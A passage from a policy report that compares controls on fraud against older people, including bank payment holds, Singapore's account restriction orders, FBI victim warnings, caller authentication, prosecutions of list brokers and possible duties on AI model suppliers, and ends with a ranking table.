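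The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) describes penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach and a right for victims to sue. Under draft rules, victims would also automatically get back verified losses under A$3,000, without a full investigation. These refunds would be quick and cheap to run, but they would cover little of the money older people lose if Australia resembles the US, where reported losses over $100,000 make up 70% of the total.

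Singapore has gone furthest in overriding customers' payment decisions. Since July 2025, police there have been able to order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the police reasonably believe the person is about to send money to a scammer. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) states that an order can also cover withdrawals and credit. Orders last 30 days and police can renew them up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. The person can still withdraw money for living expenses.

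Singapore's police had issued only 12 restriction orders by February 15, 2026, and had lifted one, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). That is too few to measure any effect on losses, but it suggests the police are treating the power as a last resort, as the government promised.

Unlike a voluntary warning, an order can stop a victim who refuses to believe the bank. But an adult who has broken no law may lose control of their savings for up to six months. A member of parliament asked whether banks could instead set transaction limits, so that victims need not apply for each withdrawal. That seems a sensible change. Singapore's rule is fairer than many American ones in one respect, because it depends on evidence of a scam rather than the person's age.

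### Warning people while the scam is still going on

The FBI's Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, analyses complaints to find victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud who are still paying, then contacts them directly. By the end of 2025 it had reached more than 8,100 people, 77% of whom hadn't known they were being scammed, according to the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026). Some were about to empty their retirement accounts or sell their homes. The FBI also referred 80 people for help with suicide risk.

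The estimated savings are $511 million, or about $63,000 per person. This depends on a guess about how much more each victim would have sent, and there is no comparison group. Some would have stopped without a call because they ran out of money or became suspicious. Even a quarter of the estimate would be nearly $16,000 per person, far more than a few hours of an agent's time could cost.

A warning, like a payment control, works no matter how little the fraudster spent on persuasion. The main limit is scale, since people over 60 alone filed 16,926 complaints about investment fraud in 2025. Scammers also commonly pose as federal agents in unexpected calls, which makes it harder for the FBI to warn people.

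Banks can sometimes freeze money after it has been sent if the victim reports it quickly. In 2024 the FBI alerted banks in 2,651 cases, and they froze $469 million (72%) of the $651.5 million involved, according to the FTC. Those cases covered only about 4% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. The 77% of Level Up victims who suspected nothing would have had no reason to ask for a freeze.

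### Telephone networks

Caller authentication checks whether a caller has the right to use the number on the recipient's screen. In the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where the call starts adds a digital signature that records how sure it is that the caller has this right, and the recipient's carrier checks the signature. Large US carriers have had to use the system since mid-2021, but the signature can be lost when a call passes through older equipment.

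Authentication makes it harder to imitate a bank's number, but it does not check whether the caller is honest. A seller who rents real numbers can get a good signature for each of them. The health-plan campaign that YouMail described used more than 3,000 numbers. Robocalls have stayed at roughly 50 billion a year since authentication began, though they might have increased without it.

Blocking calls adds very little to the cost of reaching someone, because each attempt costs about half a cent. Suppose carriers blocked nine out of ten attempts at random, so that a seller needed 100 attempts per conversation instead of ten. An AI call would then cost $0.97 instead of $0.52, and calling Group B would still be very profitable. A human call would cost $5.02, and the seller would lose two cents on each call to Group B. As with cancellations, the control makes human calls unprofitable before AI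 calls. Blocking protects people mainly when a carrier stops all of a seller's calls.

Carriers find out where calls come from through call tracing. Each carrier identifies the company that passed it the call, until the trail reaches the one that let the call into the US network. An industry group runs these traces. The FTC has used them to send more than 30 warning letters to internet telephone companies that carried overseas scam calls. It says this significantly disrupted the scams but gives no figures. A seller whose carrier cuts it off can also look for another carrier.

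On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from direct access to US telephone numbers, to prevent both scam calls and Chinese espionage (Phillips 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The vote is too recent to have results. Its effect will depend partly on whether callers can rent American numbers through other companies.

Singapore is trying a different approach: making genuine calls easier to recognise. Its major banks now confirm through their apps when a call comes from them, and the government is introducing a single number prefix for its own agencies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). This doesn't depend on detecting AI voices, so it should keep working as those voices improve. Older people who don't use a banking app will benefit less.

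Telephone controls also miss sellers who never call. In the FTC's 2025 data, text messages were the most commonly reported contact method for scammers, and contacts through social media led to the largest losses, at over $2 billion. The Consumer Federation of America supports a bill that would extend controls to the platforms where many of these scams begin, by requiring them to verify their advertisers' identities.

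### Companies that sell lists

The US has prosecuted data companies for supplying fraudsters who target older people. The largest case was against Epsilon, a marketing company that sold information on more than 30 million people to the operators of fraudulent mailings. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, as Winters describes. Prosecutors said its employees kept selling to such clients after learning that the authorities had acted against similar ones.

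Later in 2021, KBM Group, another marketing company, agreed to pay $42 million over similar sales. Both companies signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company meets the terms. Macromark, a list broker, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud for supplying names to fraudulent mailing campaigns.

Epsilon paid about $5 for each person whose information it sold. At infoUSA's 2007 price of 8.5 cents a name, a one in 60 chance of such a penalty would cancel the revenue from selling a name once. Companies rent the same names many times, so the actual deterrent was weaker. The three cases also depended on showing that staff knew, or had good reason to know, what their clients were doing, which makes it harder to prosecute a broker who asks no questions.

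Unlike payment controls, restricting lists raises the cost of each contact. Group C stops being worth contacting at 44 cents a name, about five times infoUSA's price. Requiring brokers to check each client and keep records might raise prices to that level for small orders. Winters goes further and proposes federal limits on what brokers can collect and sell, and a right for individuals to sue.

Controls on data suppliers would also raise the price of lists for the honest sellers and charities that use them. Fraudsters could turn to stolen data or old lists, or have an AI collect details from the web for a few cents a person. Older people with little information online would gain the most protection. No direct evidence shows that the three prosecutions reduced fraud, and the large growth in reported losses since 2020 makes any effect hard to detect.

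### Companies that supply the AI

AI suppliers seem like an obvious chokepoint, since an automated seller needs a model. Proposals for regulating them fall into three main groups.

**Customer checks.** A supplier could verify who its business customers are before letting them run sales agents. This would help investigators, who often struggle to identify the seller. The price of the check wouldn't deter anyone, since even $100 spread over 500,000 contacts adds only 0.02 cents to each. Fraudsters could get around it with false documents or a front company, while a small honest business might find it a nuisance. For voice cloning, Winters wants suppliers to confirm that the person whose voice a customer copies has consented. That seems a modest burden for real protection against calls like the one Sharon Brightwell received, though it wouldn't affect a seller using an ordinary synthetic voice.

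**Abuse monitoring.** A supplier could scan conversations for fraud. As with the AI detectors discussed earlier, most flags on single conversations would probably be false alarms, but a supplier can count flags across a whole account. If the scanner were wrong 5% of the time, an honest seller's account would have about 50 flags in 1,000 conversations and a fraudster's about 950. This assumes that the scanner's errors are random, but a lawful debt collector might trigger it on nearly every call. Monitoring would also expose older people's private conversations to another company, so suppliers would need strict limits on what they keep.

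The law could make suppliers compensate victims of their customers' fraud. In the four-group example, the AI seller pays at most $30,000 for conversations that cost buyers $850,000, so a supplier liable for all of those losses would lose money if more than about one customer in 28 were a fraudster. That would give it a strong reason to check its customers. If 1% of customers were fraudsters, covering the losses would add about 1.7 cents to the price of each conversation, which honest sellers could afford. However, suppliers can't always see what a customer does with a model, and some would refuse useful services like eHealth's to avoid the risk. A narrower rule, under which a supplier pays only if it ignored clear signs of fraud, would follow the logic of the Epsilon and Paddle cases.

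US policy has recently moved away from liability. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The Consumer Federation of America objected.

A larger weakness of all three proposals is that a seller can do without a commercial supplier. The Senate Aging Committee describes FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot without safeguards, whose sellers take cryptocurrency and use hosting companies that ignore court orders. Anyone can also download a capable model and run it privately. Tannenbaum's results suggest that a fairly small model tuned on good examples is enough for sales chats. Supplier duties would probably catch careless and lawful sellers more often than determined fraudsters. Someone who buys a fake identity to open a bank account has fewer ways around controls, because the money has to pass through a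 bank or an exchange at some point.

### Ranking the tools

The ranking below is for fraud and includes the rules on contact and disclosure discussed earlier. It gives most weight to measured effects on losses or crimes. The order is a judgement, and someone who cared more about the size of an effect than the quality of the comparison could reasonably put refunds first.

| Rank | Tool | What supports it | Main costs |
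|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment holds with trusted contacts | 15% fall in reported abuse, in a comparison of US states | Delays to lawful payments; less privacy; the contact may be the thief |
| 2 | Refunds shared between sending and receiving banks | 21% fall in UK scam payments, with no comparison group | £44 million to £56 million a year for firms; more checks; some fraud moves elsewhere |
| 3 | Direct warnings to current victims | Estimated saving of $63,000 per person, with no comparison group | Investigators' time; some alarm |
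| 4 | Limits on selling lists | Large effect in the cost example; no measured effect on fraud | Dearer marketing for honest sellers and charities |
| 5 | Consent rules backed by damages | Large effect in the cost example if callers are identifiable; courts have weakened them | Lawsuits over honest mistakes; fewer useful automated calls |
| 6 | Caller authentication and tracing | Robocall totals roughly flat since 2021 | Some lawful calls blocked; compliance costs for small carriers |
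| 7 | Duties on AI suppliers | No results yet | Less privacy; higher prices; refused customers |
| 8 | Cooling-off rights and AI disclosure | Fraudsters ignore both | Refunds and lost sales for honest sellers |

Only the first three tools have a measured or estimated effect on losses. Australia's shared duties and Singapore's account restrictions are too new to rank.

The ranking of controls is very different for lawful but harmful selling. Refund rules do not cover it, and a bank has no reason to block a payment to a licensed insurer. Recording duties and suitability rules rank first because they apply to sellers whom regulators can find, and recordings provide evidence of what the customer heard. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm either prevents. Cooling-off rights also rank higher, since an insurer will honour a cancellation.

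Trusted contacts might help in both cases. If the firm that held the 84-year-old's savings had been able to call his daughter before sending the money to the annuity company, she could have mentioned the care home. Existing laws generally allow such a call only when the firm suspects exploitation. A customer could give permission in advance for calls about any unusually large withdrawal, and could revoke it at any time. This would limit his independence much less than a hold he never agreed to.
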